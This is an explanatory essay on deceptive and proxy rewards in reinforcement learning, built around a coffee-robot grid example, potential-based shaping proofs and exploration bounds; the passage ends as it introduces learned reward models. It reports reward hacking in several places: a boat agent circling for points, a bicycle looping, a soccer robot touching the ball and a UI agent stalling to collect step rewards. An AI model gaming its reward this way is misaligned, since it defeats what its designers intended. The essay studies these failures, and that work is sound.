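# Deceptive Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: Go-Explore and the Evidence on Misleading Proxy Objectives

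## What a deceptive reward is and how it traps a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. After it acts, the program receives a number, called the reward, that scores what it just did, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect higher rewards. Engineers train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models this way, and in each case someone first has to decide what the reward will be.

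A reward is deceptive when following it step by step leads the program away from the task the reward's designer intended. This can happen because the program never finds the intended behaviour, even though it would earn the most reward, or because a different behaviour earns more. A better search method helps in the first case, but in the second it finds the wrong behaviour sooner.

### Agents, returns and rewards

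The *agent* is the program that learns. At each step, it is in some *state*, such as a simple robot's position in a room, and picks an *action*, such as moving left. The environment responds with a new state and a reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. An *episode* is one run from start to finish.

The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, which is the total reward over the run and not just the next payment. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1:

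return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third of its full value. With γ at 0.5, it counts for about a thousandth. The optimal, or best, policy is the one with the highest expected return. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, as a small example below will show.

An agent begins without knowing which actions lead to reward, so it has to try some that do not look promising. The usual method is random exploration. In ε-greedy ("epsilon-greedy") exploration, the agent takes the action that currently looks best most of the time, and with a small probability ε it takes one at random.

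Suppose the task is to get a robot to a coffee machine. The *task goal* is what the designer wants done, whether or not the reward expresses it. A *sparse reward* arrives only rarely, such as one point for reaching the machine. A *dense reward* arrives at most or all steps, such as a penalty based on the robot's current distance from the machine. A *shaped reward* includes signals the designer added to guide learning. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe it as the sum of a true reward and a shaping reward, and they warn that the two are harder to distinguish when nobody has written down the true reward, as with driving. A *proxy reward* is any reward that stands in for the task goal and can differ from it. A *learned reward* is a proxy produced by a model trained on human judgements, demonstrations or other data.

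These labels overlap, and none of them determines whether a reward is good. Distance to the machine is both a dense reward and a proxy, and a designer who adds it to a point for arrival has made a shaped reward.

### The definition and where it came from

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), which describes an exploration algorithm from Uber AI, argues that deceptive rewards are even harder to learn from than sparse ones. With sparse rewards, an agent may need hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. With deceptive rewards, the agent receives "misleading feedback for reaching the overall global objective", which can leave it stuck on a *local optimum*, a behaviour that every small change makes worse, although a very different behaviour is better.

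*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household robot sent to a coffee machine. If the robot earns a reward only on arrival, it may need a long run of correct moves before it learns anything. The obvious fix is to reward it for reducing its straight-line distance to the machine, which gives it feedback at every step but may lead it into a dead end. The paper distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, which means obtaining high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend, such as knocking over furniture or driving through a wall to get to the machine. By contrast, the robot in the dead end may score poorly even on the reward it was given.

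Their other example, from 2019, has a reward that looks more harmless. A robot searches a disaster area for survivors, who are few, so the reward is sparse. Because the robot is expensive, the designer also penalises damage to it. But early in training, exploring is much more likely to end in damage than in finding a survivor, so the penalty teaches the robot not to explore. Ecoffet and colleagues report a similar problem in the Atari game Pitfall, which scatters 32 positive rewards over 255 rooms and deducts a few points for many ordinary actions. Standard algorithms learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

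The word "deception" comes from research on genetic algorithms, which breed candidate solutions by keeping the ones that score best for fitness. Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, credit Goldberg (1987) with the point that increasing fitness does not always lead to the best solution. When they scored agents by distance to the goal, all 50 runs solved a maze with misleading dead ends, but none of the 50 solved a harder maze where agents had to move well away from the goal before they could reach it.

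The "overall global objective" in the definition could mean either the highest total reward or what the designer wanted. *Superstition in the Network* (2019), a study of game-playing agents, uses the first meaning and defines deceptive games as ones whose reward structure leads away from an optimal policy. The owner of the coffee robot, however, cares about coffee, and whether the policy that earns the most reward also gets the coffee depends on the reward values.

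### A robot on a grid

The coffee robot moves on a grid of five columns and three rows. Cells are written as (column, row), counting from zero, with row 0 at the bottom. The robot starts at (0,0) and the machine is at (4,0). Walls fill (3,0) and (3,1), so the only way round is through the top row. The robot can move up, down, left or right. A move into a wall or the edge leaves it where it is, which amounts to waiting. Each move incurs a penalty equal to the Manhattan distance (columns plus rows, ignoring walls) to the machine from the cell where the robot ends up. The episode ends when the robot reaches the machine.

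The robot first moves right to (1,0), with a penalty of 3, and then right again to (2,0), with a penalty of 2. The best route to the machine begins with the same two moves. The robot then reaches the wall, where it can either wait forever or go around in six moves.

| Move | Cell reached | Reward on the detour | Reward for waiting at (2,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,1) | −3 | −2 |
| 2 | (2,2) | −4 | −2 |
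| 3 | (3,2) | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | (4,2) | −2 | −2 |
| 5 | (4,1) | −1 | −2 |
| 6 | (4,0), the machine | 0, and the episode ends | −2, and so on for ever |

The first two moves take the robot away from the machine, and each looks worse than staying put. The detour's penalty per step drops below that of waiting only at the fifth move.

With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. The detour is worth −(3 + 0.9×4 + 0.81×3 + 0.729×2 + 0.6561×1), or about −11.1. The best policy is therefore to take the detour, as the designer wanted. But waiting has the better discounted running total for the first seven steps after the decision, and falls behind only on the eighth.

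An agent that cares about long-run return, and not just the next reward, can still get stuck here. Suppose the robot has settled into waiting and has never been beyond (2,2). Stepping up to (2,1) and coming straight back is worth −21, against −20 for staying. From (2,1), going up once more before returning is worth −22.9, against −20 for returning at once. Every small departure the robot has tried came out worse, and its estimates are accurate for everything it has tried. It is stuck at a local optimum, because the policy that would earn −11.1 requires going just beyond where it has been.

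### Search failure and specification failure

Leave the grid and the rewards alone and change the discount factor to 0.5. Waiting is now worth −2/(1 − 0.5) = −4. The detour is worth −(3 + 2 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.0625), or about −6.1. Waiting wins. The robot that stands facing the wall for ever has found the best policy there is, and no amount of exploration will get anyone any coffee. (The changeover falls between discount factors of 0.78 and 0.79.)

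A *search failure* occurs when the reward's best policy is the intended one but the learner does not find it. A *specification failure* occurs when the reward's best policy is not the intended one, so even a perfect optimiser goes wrong. A perfect optimiser would do what the designer wanted at 0.9 but not at 0.5, so only the 0.5 case is a specification failure.

An engineer cannot tell the two cases apart by watching the robot, because in both it stands against the wall at (2,0). The engineer has to work out the best policy, or at least find one that scores higher than the robot's current policy, before deciding whether to improve the search or rewrite the reward.

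The specification can be at fault even though the penalty for each move is the same in both cases. The discount factor helps determine which policy is best, so it is part of the problem the designer has set. Knox and colleagues also treat it this way, listing it with the reward function, the termination conditions and the length of a time step among the things a researcher should report. They also state the principle behind the test, that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

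By this test, an example in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the reinforcement learning of language models, is a search failure. A model earns reward both for a correct answer and for putting its answer in a box, the required format. The problems are too hard for it, but it can easily put a number in a box, so the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero. The book concludes that a model optimises what you measured and not what you meant. I think that diagnosis is too quick here, because the reward also measures correctness, and a perfect optimiser would earn both rewards.

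*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a clear example of specification failure with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step, and then the goal, where it receives a large reward M. After the goal it returns to the common state and usually stays there for a long time. The intended policy keeps making the trip. If a proxy reward gives M/20 for being in the intermediate state because it leads to the goal, an agent that stays there collects M/20 per step. The intended policy averages only about M/100 per step if a round trip takes about 100 steps. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

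Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen however slightly the proxy mixes the value of a means into the reward. For any fixed degree of mixing, if M is large enough and the stay in the common state is long enough, the best policy under the proxy is the worst one under the true reward. Exploration does not fix this, because an agent can visit all three states and still prefer the wrong one.

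*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) sets a much stricter standard. It counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any pair of policies in opposite orders. The grid fails this standard even at a discount factor of 0.9. For example, a robot that dawdles for ten steps in the top left corner and then walks to the machine gets there, which the waiting robot never does, but it incurs more than twice the penalty. The perfect-optimiser test checks only the top of the ranking, so a proxy can pass it and still misrank the policies further down. Training that stops short of the optimum ends up among those policies, so the stricter standard matters, although it is very hard to meet.

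### Why random moves rarely help

With the discount factor of 0.9, the only fault is in the search, so we might expect a robot that sometimes moves at random to find the way round by chance.

Suppose a robot is greedy for immediate reward but picks one of four moves at random 10% of the time. Any particular move it would not otherwise make then has probability 0.1/4, or one in 40. To get from (2,0) to (2,2), it needs two such moves in a row, which happens about once in 1,600 tries. Even then it has not escaped the trap, because the moves onward and back from (2,2) both lead to a cell at distance 3, and a greedy robot has no reason to prefer either.

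That detour had two unattractive moves. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens when the detour is longer. It compares three grid worlds with the same layout and the same best policy, a walk of 13 moves from start to goal that leaves no time for a wrong turn. In the first world, the only reward is 1 at the goal. The second adds small rewards along the route. The third adds small rewards that lead away from the route into a corner.

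An ε-greedy learner does well with the helpful trail. With the distracting trail it learns to follow the crumbs into the corner and gets stuck there. To measure how stuck, Dann and colleagues define a quantity they call the myopic exploration gap: roughly, how much better some other policy is than the current one, scaled down by how rarely random exploration gathers evidence of it. Their bound on the number of episodes an agent may waste on poor policies grows with the inverse square of this gap. Write A for the number of actions and H for the length of the episode. When the only reward is at the goal, many poor policies have a gap of

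½ (ε/A)^(H/2)

and a learner that has eaten all the distracting crumbs has exactly the same gap. Squaring and inverting gives a number of episodes that grows like (A/ε)^H. With helpful crumbs every B steps, the exponent is B instead of H.

For the coffee robot, A/ε is 40, and 40² gives the 1,600 tries. Thirteen such moves in a row would take about 7 × 10²⁰ tries. Once the learner has followed the trail to its end, the misleading dense reward therefore helps it no more than a reward that gives no guidance. The common claim that dense rewards are easy to learn from and sparse ones are hard holds only if the extra rewards lie along the right path.

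*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls this kind of exploration "dithering" and attributes its weakness to short-sightedness. The agent makes each random move independently, and nothing in the method makes it give up reward for several steps in a row to learn something at the end of them, which it would have to do in the grid.

### How the policy chooses its own training data

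A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own training data, whereas in most machine learning the data exist before training begins. The agent's current policy determines which states it visits, and it uses the data from those visits to form its next policy, which determines the states it visits after that. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) describes this loop as one reason why deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks on the gathered data, is hard to analyse.

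A misleading reward also becomes a trap because the robot can learn only from experience it has gathered. Every step it spends at (2,0) adds another record of the penalty for waiting, while it collects almost no data about (2,2) and none about the cells beyond. After a thousand more steps of training, the robot would be surer about waiting but know no more about the alternative. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) traces deceptive rewards to the same limitation. In its test, which resembles the grid, a simulated agent receives a penalty at each step for its distance from a goal, and a wall stands in the way. With a four-legged robot, the wall kept a plain evolutionary method from even learning to walk forward.

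Designers often reduce random exploration as training goes on, which can strengthen this loop. The practice makes sense if the agent has already found what it needs, but otherwise it leaves the agent stuck with a worse option. In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave agents an easily reached goal with a low reward and a harder one with a high reward. Their method multiplies rewards by a factor that grows during training, which gives recent experience more weight. When the factor grew quickly, agents settled on the easy goal more often. Reducing random exploration more slowly made this happen less. Both results fit the loop, since a trapped agent's recent experience comes mostly from the trap.

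*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the rescue robot case. An agent has to find an invisible path across a grid and remember where it runs. A step off the path sends the agent back. In one version, the agent also loses 1/128 of a point for each step off the path, compared with the 1 point it earns for success. An agent that has learned the path never incurs this penalty, so the best policy is the same with or without it. By the perfect-optimiser test, any harm the penalty does is a search failure.

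Without the penalty, the five types of network with a memory succeeded between 14% and 20% of the time. With it, all five scored 0%, as did a sixth type without memory. For the last 80% of training, the median number of falls per episode was zero, and episodes ran to the full limit of 128 steps. The agents still moved fairly randomly, but only among cells they already knew to be safe. The part of the system that predicts future reward had an error close to zero, because so little happened in each episode that the reward was easy to predict.

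A small positive reward did similar damage. When Malegaonkar and colleagues gave agents 0.1/128 of a point for returning to cells they had already visited, success among the networks with memory fell to between 2% and 7%. At their discount factor of 0.995, collecting that reward forever is worth about 0.16 points, well short of the 1 point for finishing. As before, the added reward did not change the best policy, but the agents failed to find it.

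In a second maze, however, where the agent had to look at an object and remember it, a matched penalty on movement caused no such collapse. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute this to the agent having nowhere to stay indefinitely without being penalized.

Learners meet traps like these less often on standard benchmarks than the theory might suggest. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) computed the exact best policy for 155 benchmark tasks without randomness, including Atari games and small grid worlds. They then scored every action by the average return an agent would get if it took that action and acted completely at random afterward. In about two-thirds of the tasks, always choosing the highest-scoring action was optimal.

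Where this fails, the right action looks worse than a wrong one when followed by random play, which is close to the deception in the grid. PPO, one of the most popular standard algorithms, also struggles in these cases. It found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 tasks where the right action looked best under random play, but in only 15 of the 51 where it did not.

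## How added rewards change the goal, and when they cannot

The coffee robot got stuck because its penalty grew with its distance from the machine. A designer who finds it standing against the wall might reward progress instead of penalizing distance. On the grid, that change gets the robot moving, but it can still fail to get coffee.

### A bonus for progress can pay for a loop

Suppose the robot now earns 1 for each move that brings it nearer to the machine, nothing for any other move, and a bonus G when it arrives. The layout and the discount factor of 0.9 stay as they were. At (4,1), the robot is one step from the machine. Entering pays 1 + G and ends the episode. But the robot can also step back to (4,2) for nothing, step forward again for 1, and keep going. Doing that forever is worth

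0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74

so a robot that maximises its return will refuse any goal bonus below about 3.74. With a bonus that small, the best policy from the start is to go all the way round the wall, stop at the cell next to the machine, and pace there forever. This is a specification failure, since a perfect optimiser would do the same.

The robot gains by looping because it is rewarded for coming nearer and not penalized for moving away. The bonus needed to make entering better than looping depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, the loop is worth nearly 50, and the bonus has to exceed about 48.7. Below about 0.62, entering is better even without a bonus. This reward therefore goes wrong when the discount factor is high, whereas the distance penalty went wrong when it was low.

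Designers can check for such loops in advance. A reward of ε at every step, collected forever, is worth ε/(1 − γ). Malegaonkar and colleagues used this sum to keep their small reward for returning to familiar cells from outweighing the reward for success. Strictly, the reward for success should also be discounted, since it comes later, but even at the end of a 128-step episode it is worth about 0.53, more than three times the loop's total.

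### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known early case, in which an agent was trained to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When the agent was rewarded for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) tells of a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible.

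OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a third case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. According to OpenAI, this was also more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. The intended policy therefore cannot be the best one under this reward, and better exploration would not have helped.

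DeepMind (2020) presents the boat as a case of reward shaping, in which an added reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy. In OpenAI's account, however, the points were the game's own score, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. The agent had no separate reward for finishing that the points could distort. The difference matters because a safer way of adding rewards only helps if the original reward expresses the task.

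Agents that operate software can run into the same problem. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) trains an agent to use iPhone apps, with rewards for individual steps as well as for completing the task. The agent learned to prolong its attempts to collect more step rewards. The remedy was to discount the step rewards by a factor of 1/2 and leave the final reward undiscounted. If each step earns the same reward d, the discounted value of stalling can then never exceed 2d, however long the agent stalls. This limits the incentive to stall but doesn't remove it, because each extra step still adds some reward.

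### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to pay for progress without making loops worthwhile. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which works like a height on a map. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward on top of the original one:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that, under conditions discussed below, this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any potential function, even a badly chosen one.

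The proof adds up the extra rewards along a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂), and to every potential in between. After n steps only the two ends are left:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded, γ is below 1, and the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

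Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. It therefore meets the strict standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, under which a proxy may not rank any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. But it preserves the ranking under the original reward even if that ranking was wrong. With a discount factor of 0.5, the distance penalty made waiting at the wall the best policy. No potential can change that, and none would get the boat out of the lagoon.

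To check the theorem on the grid, let Φ be minus the distance to the machine, and let the goal bonus G be the only original reward. From (4,1), entering the machine earns 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 in shaping, plus G. Stepping back earns −0.8 and returning earns 1.1, so pacing forever is worth

(−0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1)/(1 − 0.81) = 1

The shaping no longer favours either choice, and any positive goal bonus decides the matter.

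Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, summarizes the result: no cycle yields a net benefit from the shaping. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the undiscounted version, in which the extra rewards around any cycle must add up to zero. With discounting, a loop can still yield positive extra rewards. A robot that waits at (4,1) receives 0.1 at every step, but the discounted total over an endless run is also 1, so the robot gains no more by waiting than by entering.

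The slides also call the potential-based form necessary, which is true only in the sense that any other rule F for adding rewards makes a worse route come out ahead for some choice of original rewards. To show this, we can define Φ(s) as minus the reward F gives for ending the episode directly from s. Because F is not potential-based, it gives some move from s to s′ a reward other than γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Going from s through s′ to the end therefore earns a different shaping total from ending at once. If the original rewards make the route with less shaping better by half that difference, adding F makes the other route come out ahead.

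So for every rule of another form, there is some task where it makes the wrong behavior optimal. A designer who knows the task may still use such a rule safely. On the grid, the plain reward for progress does no harm if the goal bonus is 5, because entering the goal then yields 6 and the loop yields only 4.74. The guarantee is most useful when the designer cannot do that calculation.

### Where the episode ends

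The proof works only if the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) disappears. When the episode stops at step n, this requires the final state to have a potential of zero.

Suppose the designer subtracts 10 from every potential on the grid, including the machine's. The differences between potentials stay the same, but waiting at (4,1) now earns more than entering the machine. Entering earns 0.9 × (−10) + 11 = 2, while waiting earns 1.1 per step, or 11 in total after discounting. The robot will therefore wait if the goal bonus is below 9. If the designer sets the machine's potential back to zero and leaves the other cells alone, entering also earns 11 and the two choices tie again.

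Most training uses time limits, which cause the same difficulty. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) writes the shaped return of an episode of H steps as the original return plus γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). The agent's policy affects the final state, s_H, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original return.

The standard fix, which Grześ proposed in 2017, is to count the last state's potential as zero wherever the episode stops. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only original reward is at the goal, this gives every episode that misses the goal the same return. A coffee robot that runs out of time one step from the machine scores no better than one that spent the episode against the wall. The paper therefore keeps the final potentials and gives up the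 guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

*Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long computer workflows, makes the same choice and works out how much it could go wrong. Its training method compares several attempts at the same task, so it gives no learning signal when every attempt gets the same score. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all of 16 attempts in 44% of cases. *Tev* therefore adds λΦ to the final score, where Φ measures how much of the workflow the agent has completed and λ is 0.25.

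This can favour the wrong agent. Suppose one agent never finishes but always comes very close, while another finishes 19% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. If Φ runs from 0 to 1, the first scores about 0.25 and the second 0.19 × 1.25, or about 0.24. *Tev* proves that the shaped score can rank the less successful agent higher only if the two success rates differ by less than 0.2 and the agents' failures differ in roughly this way. That seems acceptable when the alternative is no signal, though 20 percentage points is a large difference to misjudge once an agent has become competent.

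Researchers have also extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, as long as the formula uses the value that applies at each step. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) uses this result to convert exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching new or surprising states, so that they don't change the optimal policy. The method sets the potential to zero at the last step of each episode.

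A potential can depend on the action as well as the state, but then the agent has to correct for it. A potential that depends only on the state lowers the best return available after each action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions does not change. If the potential is Φ(s, a), the shift depends on the action, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each action's value before comparing them. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) sets out this correction.

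Preserving the optimal policy is harder when the designer wants to turn arbitrary advice into a potential while the agent is learning. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that later work showed one well-known method for doing this can change the optimal policy after all. The suggested replacement fades the added reward to zero by the end of training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes more broadly that the classical guarantee covers a fixed potential, whereas many current systems revise their shaping as they learn.

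### The robot can still get stuck

The theorem concerns which policy is best and does not guarantee that a learner will find that policy. On the grid, a short-sighted learner still fails to find it.

If Φ is minus the distance, a robot at (2,0) earns 0.2 for waiting and −0.7 for the first move of the detour. The table shows the running totals for both choices, discounted at 0.9 and excluding the goal bonus.

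| Move | Cell reached on the detour | Shaping reward for the move | Running total, detour | Running total, waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,1) | −0.7 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | (2,2) | −0.6 | −1.24 | 0.38 |
| 3 | (3,2) | 1.3 | −0.19 | 0.54 |
| 4 | (4,2) | 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | (4,1) | 1.1 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| 6 | (4,0), the machine | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.94 |

The waiting robot's total also rises slowly towards 2, as the theorem requires. The detour's total matches it at the fourth move and exceeds it from the fifth, whereas under the original distance penalty this took until the eighth. The shaping makes the trap easier to escape, but a learner that looks no more than three moves ahead will still stay where it is.

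A better potential would get the robot out. If Φ is minus the number of moves the robot needs to reach the machine by going round the wall, the potential is −6 at (2,0) and −5 at (2,1). Waiting now earns 0.6 and the first detour move earns 1.5, so even a robot that maximizes only its next reward sets off in the right direction. But a designer who can write down that potential already knows the way to the machine, which is what the robot was supposed to learn.

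### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora gives another explanation of why the shaping is harmless and sometimes of little help. Many algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. After every move, the algorithm shifts the relevant entry part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

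One learner starts with a table of Q-values and receives potential-based shaping rewards. A second learner receives no shaping rewards but starts with the same table, with Φ(s) added to each value for state s. Wiewiora proves that if both have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts.

The proof is by induction. Before any learning, neither table has changed. Suppose the changes have matched so far, and both learners move from s to s′. The shaped learner's extra reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its error. The other learner's highest Q-value in s′ is larger by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to its error, and its current estimate for s is larger by Φ(s), which reduces its error by Φ(s). The two errors are therefore equal, and so are the updates.

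The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most methods for choosing actions, including ε-greedy exploration, depend only on the differences between action values, so the two learners also behave identically. For a learner with a table, potential-based shaping is therefore a set of initial guesses. Once experience has gradually corrected them, the shaping no longer affects the learner's choices.

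Whether the guesses help depends on whether they are too high or too low. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if the guesses are below the true values, a learner may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. If they are above the true values and the environment has no randomness, the time is only polynomial. High guesses make the learner explore, because actions it has not yet tried still look good.

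Minus the distance is the bad kind of guess. When the goal bonus is the only original reward, no true value on the grid is negative, but this guess makes every starting value away from the machine negative. At (2,0), all the actions start at −2. When the robot waits there, the target is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, so its estimate for waiting rises. When it tries the detour, the target is 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7, so its estimate for the detour falls. A robot that follows its estimates will wait, raise its estimate for waiting, and wait again.

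Adding 10 to the potential of every cell except the machine reverses this. Waiting at (2,0) now has a starting value of 8 and a target of 7.2, so each wait lowers its value, and the robot goes on to explore other actions. If the goal bonus is 1, all the starting values are above the true values and the polynomial result applies. Both potentials are equally safe under the theorem, even though the earlier one reinforces the trap.

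This exact equivalence holds for learners that store a separate value for each state and action. Wiewiora suggests that such learners should use the potentials as their initial values instead of adding shaping rewards, but that shaping may still be useful when states vary continuously and the learner cannot store a value for each one.

### When shaping speeds up learning

Engineers shape rewards because it often works, and they seldom use the potential-based form. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) observe that practitioners mostly rely on hand-made rewards that may well be biased, rather than on exploration methods with better theoretical guarantees. They explain that a general exploration method may have to visit every state at least once, while a well-designed shaped reward lets the agent ignore most of them.

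To make this precise, they give the agent a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of V*(s), the best return available from each state. The estimate may be wrong, as long as the true value never exceeds it by more than a known factor β:

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

Their algorithm uses Ṽ to scale its exploration bonuses instead of adding it to the reward. The bonus for an action tried N times is roughly Ṽ/√N, so the agent explores unpromising areas less. The algorithm also caps its value estimate for each state at βṼ(s).

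The cap lets the agent rule out actions. If the most generous estimate for an action, its immediate reward plus the capped value of the next state, falls short of V*(s) by some margin Δ, the agent stops taking that action after enough tries. The number of tries needed grows with the square of β/Δ, so a loose estimate or a narrow margin slows the process. Any states that the agent can reach only through such actions drop out of the search. Gupta and colleagues prove that the main term in their bound on the agent's total losses depends on the number of states that remain, rather than the number in the whole environment.

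They tested this in three mazes. In one, the agent starts in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on the left, so everything on the right is irrelevant. Shaping helped a lot there, but much less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. The cap usually contributed more than the other change to the algorithm. Poor estimates did little damage in an open grid unless they were very poor, but they slowed learning badly in the corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal.

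The estimates in these maze tests were the true values multiplied by random errors, which is a more favourable case than a guess such as straight-line distance. The condition on Ṽ still explains which mistakes are tolerable. An estimate that ignores walls is too high for the cells beside them, and the agent loses time discovering this. If the estimate is too low along the right route and β does not make up for it, the cap can prevent the agent from finding that route.

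Which behavior is rewarded matters more than how often. In the invisible-path maze, Malegaonkar and colleagues gave agents a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, and success among the networks with memory rose from at most 20% to between 26% and 75%. Equally frequent rewards for returning to known cells had reduced success to almost nothing. In another task, the agent had to repeat ten symbols in reverse order and received either a tenth of a point for each correct symbol as it went or the same total at the end. The best networks got the whole sequence right about 90% of the time under both rewards.

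Added rewards can also help early in training but hinder it later. *AtomicRL* (2026) compared continuous rewards for progress with less frequent rewards for completing subtasks, on long robot-handling tasks. The less frequent rewards did better with the paper's own training algorithm. The continuous rewards gave useful guidance while the robot rarely succeeded, but later seemed to steer training towards small local gains, so the method gradually reduces the added reward.

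Malegaonkar and colleagues also formally define when a reward is enough to guide an agent one step at a time. They call a reward *potentially sparse* if adding some potential-based correction would improve the performance of an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If no such correction would help, the reward is *potentially dense*. Under their theorem, "Dense rewards need no lookahead", an agent with a potentially dense reward can choose each action by its immediate reward alone and still be optimal. For tasks that require memory, the theorem applies only if it is also impossible to reproduce the rewards without tracking what the agent has to remember.

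The proof uses V* as the potential. The shaped reward for an action then becomes

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

On average, the shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for any other, since it measures how much return the agent gives up by taking that action. An agent that maximises the shaped reward one step at a time therefore acts optimally. If no potential, including this one, can improve on the unshaped reward, the unshaped reward must already lead to an optimal policy.

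The result follows almost directly from the definition, and Malegaonkar and colleagues say it concerns planning, not how a learning algorithm converges. Still, the definition identifies the right cases. In one of their examples, an agent can look at a cue before choosing between two objects, but looking earns no immediate reward. An agent guided by immediate reward has no reason to prefer looking to the three other actions, so it looks a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses. It picks the right object 62.5% of the time, when it could do so every time. The distance penalty on the coffee grid is also potentially sparse, although the robot receives it at nearly every step. If the robot is guided by immediate reward alone, it waits at the wall for a return of −20, but with V* as the potential it would walk round for −11.1.

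## How learned rewards drift from the task

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, but for many tasks nobody can write a reward that expresses the goal. People can tell a helpful answer from an unhelpful one, or a robot that feeds a patient from one that spills the food, but they cannot give a formula for the difference. Engineers therefore collect people's judgements, train a model to predict them, and use the predictions as the reward.

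### From comparisons to a reward

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. The agent first learns to copy recordings of an expert player. It then plays by itself, and an annotator marks the better clip in each of many pairs taken from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to assign each screen a number so that preferred clips get higher totals. The agent trains with those numbers as its reward, and the process repeats with clips from its new play. A full run used 6,800 labels over 50 million steps. In most experiments, a program that read the game score stood in for the human annotator.

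The recordings can also supply comparisons. The program pairs a clip of the expert with an early clip of the agent and automatically marks the expert's as better.

To fit the model, Ibarz and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also standard for language models, where the annotator compares two answers instead of two clips. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 is

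P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

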